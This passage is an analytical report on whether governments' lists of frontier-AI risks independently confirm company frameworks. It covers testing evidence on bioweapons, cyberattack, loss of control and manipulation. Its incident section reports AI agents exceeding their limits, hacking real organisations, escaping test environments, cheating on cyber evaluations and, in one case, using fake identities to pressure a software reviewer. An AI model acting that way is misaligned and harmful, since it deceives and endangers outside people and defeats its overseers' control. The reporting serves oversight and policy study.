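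The wording of the announcement suggests that its authors also had the Code in mind. They described misaligned models that might interfere with people's ability to "direct, modify or shut down" them. The Code's drafters had used the same three verbs in the same order ten weeks earlier, in their definition of loss of control. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) is about risks from "high-impact capabilities", which is the AI Act's term for what brings a model under its strictest duties. Google had also agreed to sign the Code that summer. (The borrowing could have gone the other way, since developers commented on the drafts and someone at Google may have suggested the three verbs.)

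The most likely explanation is that the Code influenced when Google DeepMind added the domain and how it reorganised its framework, while the company's research supplied the content. The company kept working on the subject after it met the formal requirement. Google DeepMind (2026) described experiments that randomly assigned people either to a comparison group without AI or to a model that steered them, with or without explicit instructions to do so. Researchers measured changes in the participants' attitudes and behaviour, and how often the model tried to manipulate them.

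Google DeepMind still treats manipulation as a lesser danger. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls the manipulation threshold "exploratory" and recommends "security level 2+" for a model that reaches it, compared with level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. The company's reasons are that harm from manipulation would develop more slowly and that society could defend itself.

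Government influence is clearer in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", a phrase from the Code. Its definition of loss of control combines the Code's three verbs with California's list of crimes by an unsupervised model.

OpenAI's document covers manipulation in much less detail than the other three risks. It sets three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, and estimates the probability and severity of harm from them. It does neither for manipulation. The law led OpenAI to include a heading for manipulation, but not yet to set a threshold for it in this document.

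### Britain's two changes of direction

British ministers changed the priorities of their AI testing institute in February 2025. At its launch in November 2023, the institute was to explore risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the renamed AI Security Institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

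Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, insisted that the institute's work would not change. Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias, including a funding competition for technical and social solutions. In *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". That claim is hard to reconcile with the aims of 2023, although the institute had always put most of its testing effort into security.

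Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" that a government agency had dropped its focus on bias, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Part of his worry was that the agency, set up for the public's safety, was becoming a national security body.

Dropping bias brought the British list closer to the companies' lists, since few safety frameworks cover bias. But the change resembles American policy at least as much. Ministers made it three days after US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that governments should not be too risk-averse about AI, and Fortune (2025) noted that Kyle "struck a very similar note". The government also announced an agreement with Anthropic the day it dropped bias, but the agreement was about using AI in public services, and none of its published terms concerned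 the institute's list of risks.

The additions have a clearer domestic origin. Ministers set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, which is responsible for policing, and made AI-generated images of child sexual abuse one of the team's subjects. Earlier that month the government had announced plans to outlaw AI tools optimised for making such images. None of the five company frameworks compared earlier treats these images as a catastrophic risk, so ministers didn't take the subject from them.

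Kyle also kept loss of control among the risks, citing the international report led by Yoshua Bengio, which raised the possibility of risks coming "from the models themselves" and not only from people who misuse them. The change of remit altered the AI Security Institute's public description more than its research. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), published that December, still covered societal effects such as political persuasion and people's emotional reliance on chatbots, as well as weapons, hacking and loss of control.

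The second change came on 30 November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that countries must agree that humans always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Burnham wants its members to adopt a "Manchester Compact" with four parts, as the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets them out:

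1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

This order reverses the emphasis of most government lists by putting control first and including the misuse of AI for weapons or hacking only as part of the fourth item. In October 2023, British officials described loss of control as hypothetical and disputed. Three years later, after two changes of prime minister, it was the main subject of the government's international policy on AI.

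Burnham was particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little or no human involvement. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, makes much the same case as Anthropic for giving AI R&D its own threshold. Burnham's statement therefore begins to close the largest gap between the company frameworks and the government lists.

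Burnham could have taken the concern from the companies. He spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November, two days before his statement. The institute's letter briefing him on the risks is dated 29 November. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, reports that the letter used OpenAI's and Anthropic's own figures for how much of their research AI was doing. OpenAI, for example, valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares.

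But the institute had put models that could create more capable models on its agenda in February 2024, so it did not need two chief executives to suggest the subject. Its conclusions were also less comfortable for the companies than their own frameworks are. According to Faisal, the letter said there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the letter also described "significant limitations" in current safety methods. The companies' reports probably made the problem seem urgent to the prime minister, but the institute had the expertise to reach its own view.

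Other leaders had taken up the subject two months earlier in a joint statement, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Brakel (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, in *We must pressure AI companies*, urging governments to make companies limit recursive self-improvement immediately. The Compact would require people to be able to step in, but Burnham did not propose a limit on automated research.

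He also continued to address the older domains. A week earlier, a cyberattack had hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, and Burnham said its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI. He ordered a review of every department's cyber defences. The Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defence, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

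### The American turn

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025. This ended the official definition of a dangerous model, which had included the evasion of human control, and the duty to report tests for self-replication. It also removed the main presidential backing for the work Biden had directed agencies to do on discrimination by AI systems.

Three days later, Trump signed an order calling for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, his administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on managing AI risk. A separate order that month told federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

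The rule against ideological bias in AI is the clearest case of a government adding something to its AI policy that did not come from the companies' frameworks. No leading company lists ideological bias in its safety framework. The rule reflects a political concern of the president's, and companies had little reason to ask for it because it makes selling to the government harder. However, officials made it a condition for government purchases, not a catastrophic risk to test for before release.

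The other addition was foreign AI. The testing centre's mandate already covered adversaries' systems, including any hidden backdoors, and the Action Plan told the Commerce Department to check Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. When the centre tested DeepSeek's models that September, it reported that they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models did.

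Unlike the rule on ideological bias, this addition served American companies' interests. A government report that a Chinese competitor is insecure or repeats propaganda helps them sell their own models. But the government had its own reasons, since rivalry with China had shaped American technology policy for years, including the Biden administration's limits on chip exports.

The Trump administration set out to remove its predecessor's AI policy, but it kept the part that overlapped most with national security, which covered biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The centre's mandate names all three, the Action Plan adds radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and Trump's June 2026 order went further only on cyber.

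Loss of control nearly disappeared from the government's list. The mandate does not mention it, although the Action Plan did call for research on how to understand and control AI systems. It returned in the September 2026 accord, after models had broken into outside systems. Those incidents seem to have led to its return, since argument alone had not been enough.

Biden's 2024 memorandum covered automated AI research in a narrow form, but the US government has not covered it in the same way since. The US government therefore leaves out a domain that the UK government now treats as urgent.

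### China's official framework

China's national cybersecurity standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, with guidance from the country's internet regulator. A second version followed a year later, written with help from Chinese companies and research institutes. Western companies had little or no part in either version, so the framework looks like a good test of whether another government would reach the same list without them.

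The first version does cover several of the risks on the companies' lists, including weapons, cyberattack, and AI systems that might acquire resources, copy themselves and compete with humans for control. The second version adds preventing loss of control to its guiding principles.

The wording shows that two of these entries were not written independently. Biden's October 2023 order described models that make it easier for "non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, or use" CBRN weapons. The Chinese text warned of AI making it easier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The four verbs are in the same order in the Chinese original, so the match does not come from the translation. The next clause, on cyberattack, also follows the American text, including its references to the automated discovery and exploitation of flaws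 and to a "wide range of potential targets".

The Chinese authors therefore almost certainly worked from the American order or a text derived from it, replacing radiological weapons with missiles. Part of the order's definition closely resembles the 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues. So agreement between Washington and Beijing on weapons and cyberattack is much weaker evidence than if each had written its own list. It is still evidence that Chinese officials considered the entries worth keeping, and they had no commercial reason to flatter American developers.

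Their description of loss of control is less obviously borrowed, because it includes the possibility of AI becoming self-aware, which is absent from the American definition and the main company frameworks.

China's additions are political and social. The first version lists threats to "ideological security", "cognitive warfare" that uses AI to spread false information and interfere in other countries' affairs, and algorithms that show people only what they already believe. It also covers discrimination and disruption of the traditional social order. The second version adds effects on employment, strain on energy and other resources, and emotional dependence on chatbots that behave like people.

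The EU and Britain share some of these concerns. The EU's category of harmful manipulation covers much of the Chinese category of cognitive warfare, and the British institute also studies emotional reliance. Other concerns reflect the interests of a one-party state. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so the political content of a chatbot's answers is a legal matter.

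Like the American rule on ideological neutrality, the Chinese rule treats the political slant of a model's answers as a problem for the state to manage. The two differ greatly in scope, since the American rule applies only to what federal agencies buy, while the Chinese one applies to services for the public. The companies leave political slant out of their frameworks because a biased answer would not meet their definitions of catastrophe.

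### Which domains survived

The United States and Britain are the best test of how durable the risk domains are, because both changed governments after publishing their first lists. Britain has had three prime ministers from two parties since its first list came out.

| Domain | United States, Biden to Trump | Britain, 2023 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Kept | Kept |
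| Cyberattack | Kept, and strengthened in 2026 | Kept, with more money in 2026 |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Missing from the testing mandate's examples, but named in the Action Plan | Never a main subject of the institute's tests |
| Loss of control | Dropped from the mandate in 2025; partly restored in 2026 | Kept, and placed first in 2026 |
| Automated AI research | In a 2024 memorandum; missing from the mandate and the accord | Part of work on autonomy; a central concern from November 2026 |
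| Manipulation and disinformation | Dropped as a general risk; foreign influence kept | Less prominent, but the institute still studies persuasion |
| Bias and discrimination | Dropped; "ideological bias" added | Moved from the institute to other programmes |

Only biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks stayed on the government lists through every change in both countries. The EU, China and nearly all the companies in METR's comparison list them too. Officials already had staff, budgets and laws for dealing with these threats, so a new government could cancel its predecessor's AI policy without changing its view of them.

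Loss of control has stayed on the British government's list of risks but has not been on the American list continuously, which suggests that its place depends largely on who is in office. Britain's well-funded institute kept studying it under each prime minister. The American centre had a smaller budget, and the new administration rewrote its mandate within five months.

Social harms had the least secure place on government lists. Both countries removed bias from the work of their testing bodies within five months of each other. Companies could not have led the way by dropping bias, because their frameworks had never covered it much. Manipulation is more secure in the EU's Code, because no single company or later minister can remove it.

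## What evidence do governments have of their own?

Governments have the most evidence of their own on cyberattacks, because their testers have measured what models can do and attackers already use AI. In biology, they have good evidence that models give useful laboratory advice, but little on whether that advice would lead to a weapon. On automated AI research, they depend largely on what companies tell them.

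A government can support its list with its own tests, company reports, published research, and real incidents. Its own tests are the best guide to what it knows for itself, because officials choose the questions. Incidents can be just as informative, but often only the company involved can see what happened.

| Domain | Government tests | Company reports | Research literature | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
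| Biological and chemical weapons | Strong on knowledge and laboratory advice | Trials of how much models help novices | Large, but much of it uses harmless stand-ins | Some users got round safeguards; no evidence that they meant harm |
| Cyberattack | The strongest of any domain | Many reports of attackers using AI | Public contests and benchmarks | Use by criminals and state-linked groups |
| Loss of control | Tests of self-replication and sabotage | Disclosures of models exceeding their limits | Laboratory studies and theory | Several in 2026, mostly during tests |
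| AI R&D | Simplified tasks | The main source | Forecasts and interviews | Hard to define |
| Manipulation | Large experiments on people | Reports of covert campaigns | Experiments on persuasion | Documented, but not widespread |

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) brought this evidence together for governments, using research published before December 2025. As with the first edition, countries and international bodies nominated the advisory panel, and the British institute helped run the secretariat. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were among its reviewers, but the writers controlled the content. They called the evidence "uneven". It was robust for some risks, including cybersecurity, but relied on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for dangers that future models might pose.

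### Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

The AI Security Institute published the most complete set of government results in December 2025, after two years of research on more than 30 models. Its staff wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best models scored about 60% higher than the biologists, which implies a score of roughly 61%.

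The institute also ran a trial to test whether models that know the answers can help beginners. It asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for a virology procedure, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for people with a model, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. For example, if 20 in 100 people succeeded with only the internet, about 54 in 100 would succeed with a model. Graders scored the protocols on a ten-point scale, and the institute checked some of them in a laboratory.

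The institute also reported that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more did better. The second finding is weaker evidence, since keener participants might have used the model more and also done better for other reasons. In another test, models found the DNA sequences they needed but struggled to assemble them into a complete design.

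The institute wrote the questions and set the expert baselines itself, so these are government findings rather than repeated company results. But it also tests models against the companies' thresholds, so the companies chose some of the questions it studies.

The international panel's report depends much more on companies for the biological evidence it reviews. Its chart comparing models with experts on weapons-related tasks uses documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Bengio and colleagues found only one published trial in which models substantially helped novices, and it was Anthropic's. Earlier trials found little or no effect, but they were small and quickly became outdated.

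No government or company can run the most direct test, which is to see whether a novice with a model can make a weapon. Treaties and national security laws restrict such research, and publishing the results might help an attacker. Researchers instead use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Some experts think the difficulty of getting equipment and regulated materials would still stop most novices, and the available tests cannot show whether those experts are right.

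The most independent American study is also less alarming than the companies' accounts. National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) is the work of a committee convened by the country's main scientific advisory body, with money partly from the Defense Department. The committee considered specialised biological tools, such as programs that predict the shape of proteins, and not chatbots in general. It reached three main findings:

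- Existing tools could design toxins, but the harm would probably be local.
- They could model a few features linked to how dangerous a pathogen is, but too little data existed to do this well.
- No tool could design a new virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one.

Someone would also still have to make the design physically, which these tools did not necessarily make easier.

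The finding about viruses has already become less reassuring. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues could cite an experiment in which a biological model generated a significantly modified virus from scratch, though the virus infects bacteria, not people. The committee had expected change and recommended that the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute adopt an "if-then" strategy. If certain data became available, officials would look for the matching ability in new models. Company frameworks use the same if-then form, but companies monitor the model, while the committee wanted officials to monitor the data as well.

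President Biden's October 2023 order listed biological weapons as a danger and directed the National Academies to do the study, so the US government named the risk before it had this assessment of it.

There is little evidence from real events. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), Anthropic reported in September 2026 that some people had bypassed its biological safeguards. Anthropic described them as working scientists and did not claim they meant harm. On 5 November the White House announced a policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA, partly because of advances in AI. The policy places duties on DNA suppliers and federally funded researchers, but not necessarily on AI developers. Officials can justify it without knowing exactly how much chatbots help attackers, because screening also stops attackers who never used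 AI.

Nuclear evidence is mostly secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US warheads, began assessing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in 2024. That year, Los Alamos National Laboratory also agreed to work with OpenAI on biology evaluations. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that the NNSA and the national laboratories had helped it build a filter that separated worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. The government knows more about nuclear weapons than any company does, but the 96% figure measures the filter's accuracy, not how much a model could help someone build a bomb, and the public has it only because Anthropic announced it.

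### Cyberattack and the Mythos models

Cyber tests are easier to run than biological ones because testers can let a model attack a simulated network without hurting anyone. When the British institute began tracking these abilities, models rarely completed tasks suited to someone with one to three years' experience. By late 2025 the best models completed about half of them, and one model had finished tasks that usually require ten years' experience.

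On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute then ran its own tests, in which Mythos Preview completed 73% of expert-level tasks. It was also the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

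AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that by May the institute had a newer version of the model, which finished the same attack in six of ten attempts. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six might be luck. The new version also completed a second simulated attack that no model had finished before, which is stronger evidence of progress.

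The institute also estimated how long a person would need for the hardest tasks that models could complete reliably. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and the newest models were ahead of that trend. METR found a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. The institute's estimate is less certain for the latest models because it included only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

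These tests may overstate the danger in some ways. The simulated networks had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. In July the institute reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so some high scores may not reflect hacking skill. Other choices, such as limiting how much computing a model may use, lower the results.

Company reports and real attacks are consistent with the test results. Bengio and colleagues concluded that criminals and state-linked groups were using general-purpose AI, mostly to speed up or scale up familiar kinds of attack. Much of that evidence comes from AI developers and security firms, which can see attackers using their products, but it rarely shows whether an attack would have failed without AI.

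In the case of Mythos, a company disclosed the ability and a government then checked it. The check was valuable because the institute had built its tests before Anthropic announced the model and could compare it with rival models. Epoch AI describes sceptics who pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. One of the institute's comparisons partly supports them, since GPT-5.5 also finished the simulated network attack in three of ten attempts. This undercuts the idea that Mythos was unique, but it suggests that the danger extends beyond one model.

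President Trump signed his order on cyber testing eight weeks after the announcement of Mythos. The timing, and the Treasury Secretary's worries about what the model could do to banks, suggest that Mythos helped to prompt the order.

### The order to suspend access

The government's most forceful action rested on much weaker public evidence. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used national security export controls against Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To comply, the company had to switch the models off for everyone.

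According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not explain its security concern in detail. Officials had described, only verbally, a possible way round Fable's safeguards, which essentially meant asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. Anthropic examined a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The company said that the US government and the British institute had both helped to test the safeguards before release. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

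Officials gave reporters a different account. Axios' *They screwed us* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the day before, concerned that users could get round the safeguards on both models. An official said Anthropic had known this could happen and released the technology anyway. Officials also complained that the company had failed to "honor" the June order on cyber testing, although that order is voluntary. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable.

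A few weeks earlier, the administration had threatened export controls after learning that a foreign company with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Sources on the government's side also told Axios that Anthropic communicated badly with the administration. The suspension may therefore have been as much about trust and foreign access as about a technical finding.

So a second company's warning set off the suspension, and the government has not published tests that support it. Amazon's motives are hard to read, since it sells its own models but has also invested heavily in Anthropic. Officials may have had classified evidence, but the public evidence shows only that the government took cyber risk seriously enough to take a product off the market, not that it had measured the risk itself. The British results are much better evidence that a government has measured the risk,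 although they led to no such action.

### When models exceeded their instructions

Until mid-2026, governments' evidence on loss of control came mainly from artificial tests. The British institute had built 20 tasks that a model might need to complete to copy itself without help. On 11 of them, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. Models did best at early steps, such as getting money and computing power, and worse at setting up a lasting copy. The institute also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming, and found none.

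The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* concluded that no model in the institute's tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour", but some models did seven months later.

That summer OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that their models had left test environments and hacked real organisations. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many of the companies' researchers thought hundreds or thousands of similar escapes might have occurred. Outsiders could learn about most of these events only from the developer.

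The institute's own incident is different because a government observed it directly. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cyber exercise in July. Staff had deliberately switched on internet access and switched off some safety filters. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. Security staff noticed unusual network traffic and shut everything down within about an hour of raising the alarm. They found no evidence of real-world harm.

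Nine of the ten runs came from 43 attempts by Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), and one came from 35 attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The gap may exaggerate the difference between the models, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. Staff had also set up some tasks wrongly, so that the agent believed it had to go beyond the intended limits to succeed, but agents sometimes went beyond them when the task was set up correctly too. The institute could not tell how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

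The incident falls well short of the loss of control that worries AI researchers most. The AISI staff regained control quickly, and the agents were trying to finish a task that people had set, not pursuing an aim of their own. In February Bengio and colleagues had judged that current systems lacked the abilities such a loss of control would require. But the incident showed that a capable model may deceive people to finish a task, without anyone telling it to, which until then had been largely a theoretical concern. In September the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had.

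American agencies responded in October with guidance that gives these events a name. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence". An event counts if it meets these conditions:

1. One or more AI agents take significant actions that neither their operator nor an attacker instructed.
2. Those actions compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures.
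3. The operator had set those limits, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or to keep people in charge.

An event can count as a control incident even if nobody outside the organisation is harmed. If an attacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, the agencies do not treat that as a control incident, because the agent was following someone's instructions. A "near-miss" is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but did not.

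The British case appears to fit the definition, partly because of the word "implicitly". Staff had not told the agents to leave real people alone because they had not thought it necessary, so a rule that covered only written instructions might have excluded the incident. The definition is also much broader than California's, which covers only catastrophic harm. An agent that made an unauthorised payment of a few dollars might meet the American definition if the agencies considered the action significant, but they left a scoring system for severity to future work.

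The guidance lists ten voluntary practices for preventing, detecting, stopping, recovering from and reporting incidents. They include restricting agents' network access, building ways to shut agents down quickly, and notifying the government. Johnson called it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments in which companies test models. The guidance followed a summer of company disclosures, so the evidence came largely from developers, but the agencies wrote the definition. This makes it a firmer step than the September accord, which a company chief executive first drafted.

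### Automated research and manipulation

Automated AI research has the least independent evidence behind it. The British institute has tested models on simplified versions of AI research tasks and found rapid progress on software work. In late 2023 models almost never completed tasks that would take a person an hour, and by mid-2025 they did so more than 40% of the time. The institute also paid Epoch AI, a research group, to interview AI researchers about how soon their work might be automated.

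Neither method lets officials measure how much faster research is going inside a company. That would take records of staff time, computing and successful experiments, which only the company has. British officials had to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's own figures when they briefed the prime minister in November 2026. Anthropic has been urging governments to act on automated research, and in June it proposed a policy covering that along with biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. The company may well be right, but it is asking officials to regulate a danger on evidence they cannot easily check.

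Most companies leave manipulation out of their frameworks, yet the British institute has tested it on large numbers of people. In one study, participants discussed political issues with AI models and reported their views before and after. Larger models changed people's minds more, but training a model specifically to persuade made more difference than size. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

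Evidence of actual harm was much weaker. The AI Security Institute surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters about the 2024 general election and estimated that 13% of those eligible to vote had used a chatbot to research election topics in the week before it. In an experiment, people who used AI to research political issues ended up no more misinformed than people who searched the internet, though the institute acknowledges that other studies have found otherwise. Bengio and colleagues found that real manipulation campaigns using AI had been documented but were not yet widespread.

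### What expert surveys add

Governments can also ask experts when tests and incidents are scarce. A Delphi study questions experts in rounds, usually showing them how the group answered before asking again. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar ran one for RAND with 24 American experts in January and February 2025, and reported it in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026).

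In early 2025, before most of the events in this section, Romanosky and colleagues asked American experts to rate 11 kinds of legal and policy measure, over three rounds, for how desirable and how feasible each would be. The experts thought most were uncertain on both counts, and became more sceptical about feasibility as the study went on. They preferred voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks, and were least hopeful about stricter rules such as mandatory audits. The study mentions cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, but the experts did not estimate how likely any of these was, so it is evidence about their views on policy rather than about the risks.

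A larger and more relevant survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked 272 experts from several countries to help rank the risks themselves. It describes models with dangerous capabilities, such as cyber operations and bioengineering, as "low-probability but high-impact" risks. Opinions like these help officials decide what to investigate, but many of the experts will have read the same company reports and research papers as the officials.

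Chinese-led work reached a similar view of where the evidence is strongest. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, had co-leaders in Beijing and Cambridge and contributors from companies including Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. It judged that criminal misuse, false information and risks to critical systems were already causing harm, but described catastrophic risks, including loss of control and self-replication, as "insufficiently understood".

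The World Internet Conference contributors also assessed how well prepared 24 countries were, and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Most of the 24 governments would probably learn of an event like the British one only if the organisation responsible chose to tell them.

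## Does the agreement show independent judgment?

Agreement between the lists is weak evidence that governments judged for themselves. Many of the bodies that wrote the lists read the same research, consulted the same specialists or copied one another's texts. Governments come closest to independent judgment on cyberattacks, because their own testers have measured the danger. They depend most on companies for evidence about automated AI research, but most governments left that domain off their lists.

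### Why copied opinions add little

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If the guru is wrong, all the followers are wrong too, so a thousand of them make his view no more credible than if he held it alone. Similarly, someone who hears a rumour from four people who all got it from one source has only one piece of evidence.

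Goldman showed that a second opinion adds evidence for a claim only if the second person is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose a company lists a danger and a ministry then lists it too. If the ministry would follow the company 80% of the time whether or not the danger was real, its agreement leaves the odds that the danger is real unchanged (0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1), even though it doesn't always follow. If the ministry checks the evidence, and would follow 80% of the time for a real danger but only 20% for a false one, its agreement makes those odds four times as high (0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4).

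Goldman described two ways a later opinion can earn this extra weight. The second person can form it without relying on the first, as when two scientists run separate experiments. Or the second person can start from the first one's reasons, look for objections the first one missed, and agree only after answering them. The British institute has done something like both. It wrote its own biology questions, and it tests models against thresholds that companies set.

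Two bodies can lack independence even if they have never been in contact. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines millions of people who all judge a chicken's sex by its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. Learning that all of them think a chicken is male is no stronger evidence than learning that one of them does, because anyone who knew their method could have predicted that they would agree. Similarly, if two safety institutes put the same questions to the same model, the second institute's agreement would add little evidence.

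On this account, copying can still provide some evidence. In another of Barnett's cases, a student copies a classmate's exam answer, but only after deciding that the classmate is reliable. The student's favourable assessment is evidence, although the copied answer adds nothing to it. Chinese officials were in a similar position when they reused American wording on weapons and cyberattacks. They had no duty to keep those entries, so choosing to keep them is some evidence of what the officials thought of them.

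Some philosophers think Goldman went too far. Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, denies that dependent opinions are worthless in general and argues that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey, whose argument Barnett discusses, holds that people who rely on others critically do add support. The dispute matters less for risk lists than for the philosophers' examples, because governments rarely copied blindly. The EU's legislators cut a caveat about defensive uses from the list they borrowed. A list that officials borrowed and edited adds some support, but less than one they drew up separately.

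### How much are ten lists worth?

A simple formula estimates how much less. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, credit it to a 1985 analysis by Clemen and Winkler. If *n* bodies give an opinion, and *r* is the average correlation between them, together they are worth this many independent bodies:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For this purpose, *r* should measure how far the bodies make the same mistakes. It is 0 if their mistakes are independent and 1 if they always make the same ones. The values of *r* in the table are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real value.

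| Number of bodies | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that under this formula the effective number can never exceed 1/r, however many bodies agree. At r = 0.5, a hundred governments and companies would count as fewer than two independent ones.

Correlation between the lists greatly weakens the evidence. If each list makes the odds that a danger is real four times as high, ten independent lists multiply the odds by about a million (4¹⁰). Ten lists multiply them by about 140 at r = 0.2, and by only about 12 at r = 0.5. These figures are rough, because Clemen and Winkler analyzed numerical estimates, while a list only includes or excludes a danger.

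Researchers have measured the problem on questions with known answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI models judged the same 1,000 items, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. By the formula, the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

Human experts also tend to agree closely. Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would sell, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Studies of medical experts found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79. Broomell and Budescu list causes of such agreement that would also apply to AI policy: experts in a field often have similar training, use similar methods, see the same data and read one another's reports.

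Those correlations probably overstate how often experts make the same mistakes, because good experts also agree when they are right. Barnett points out that two people who are each right five times in six must agree at least two-thirds of the time, even if they have never met. Agreement between a company and a ministry therefore doesn't show that one copied the other.

The same method can't estimate *r* for the risk lists. The study of AI judges had 1,000 items with known answers, but companies and governments have considered only about six domains, and nobody knows for certain which will turn out to be catastrophic. The value of *r* surely also varies between domains, so a single figure would mislead.

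### Why policies converge

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell distinguished three pressures that push organisations towards similar policies. Coercion comes from laws and from bodies on which an organisation depends. Imitation is strongest when organisations are unsure what to do. Professional norms spread through shared training and networks.

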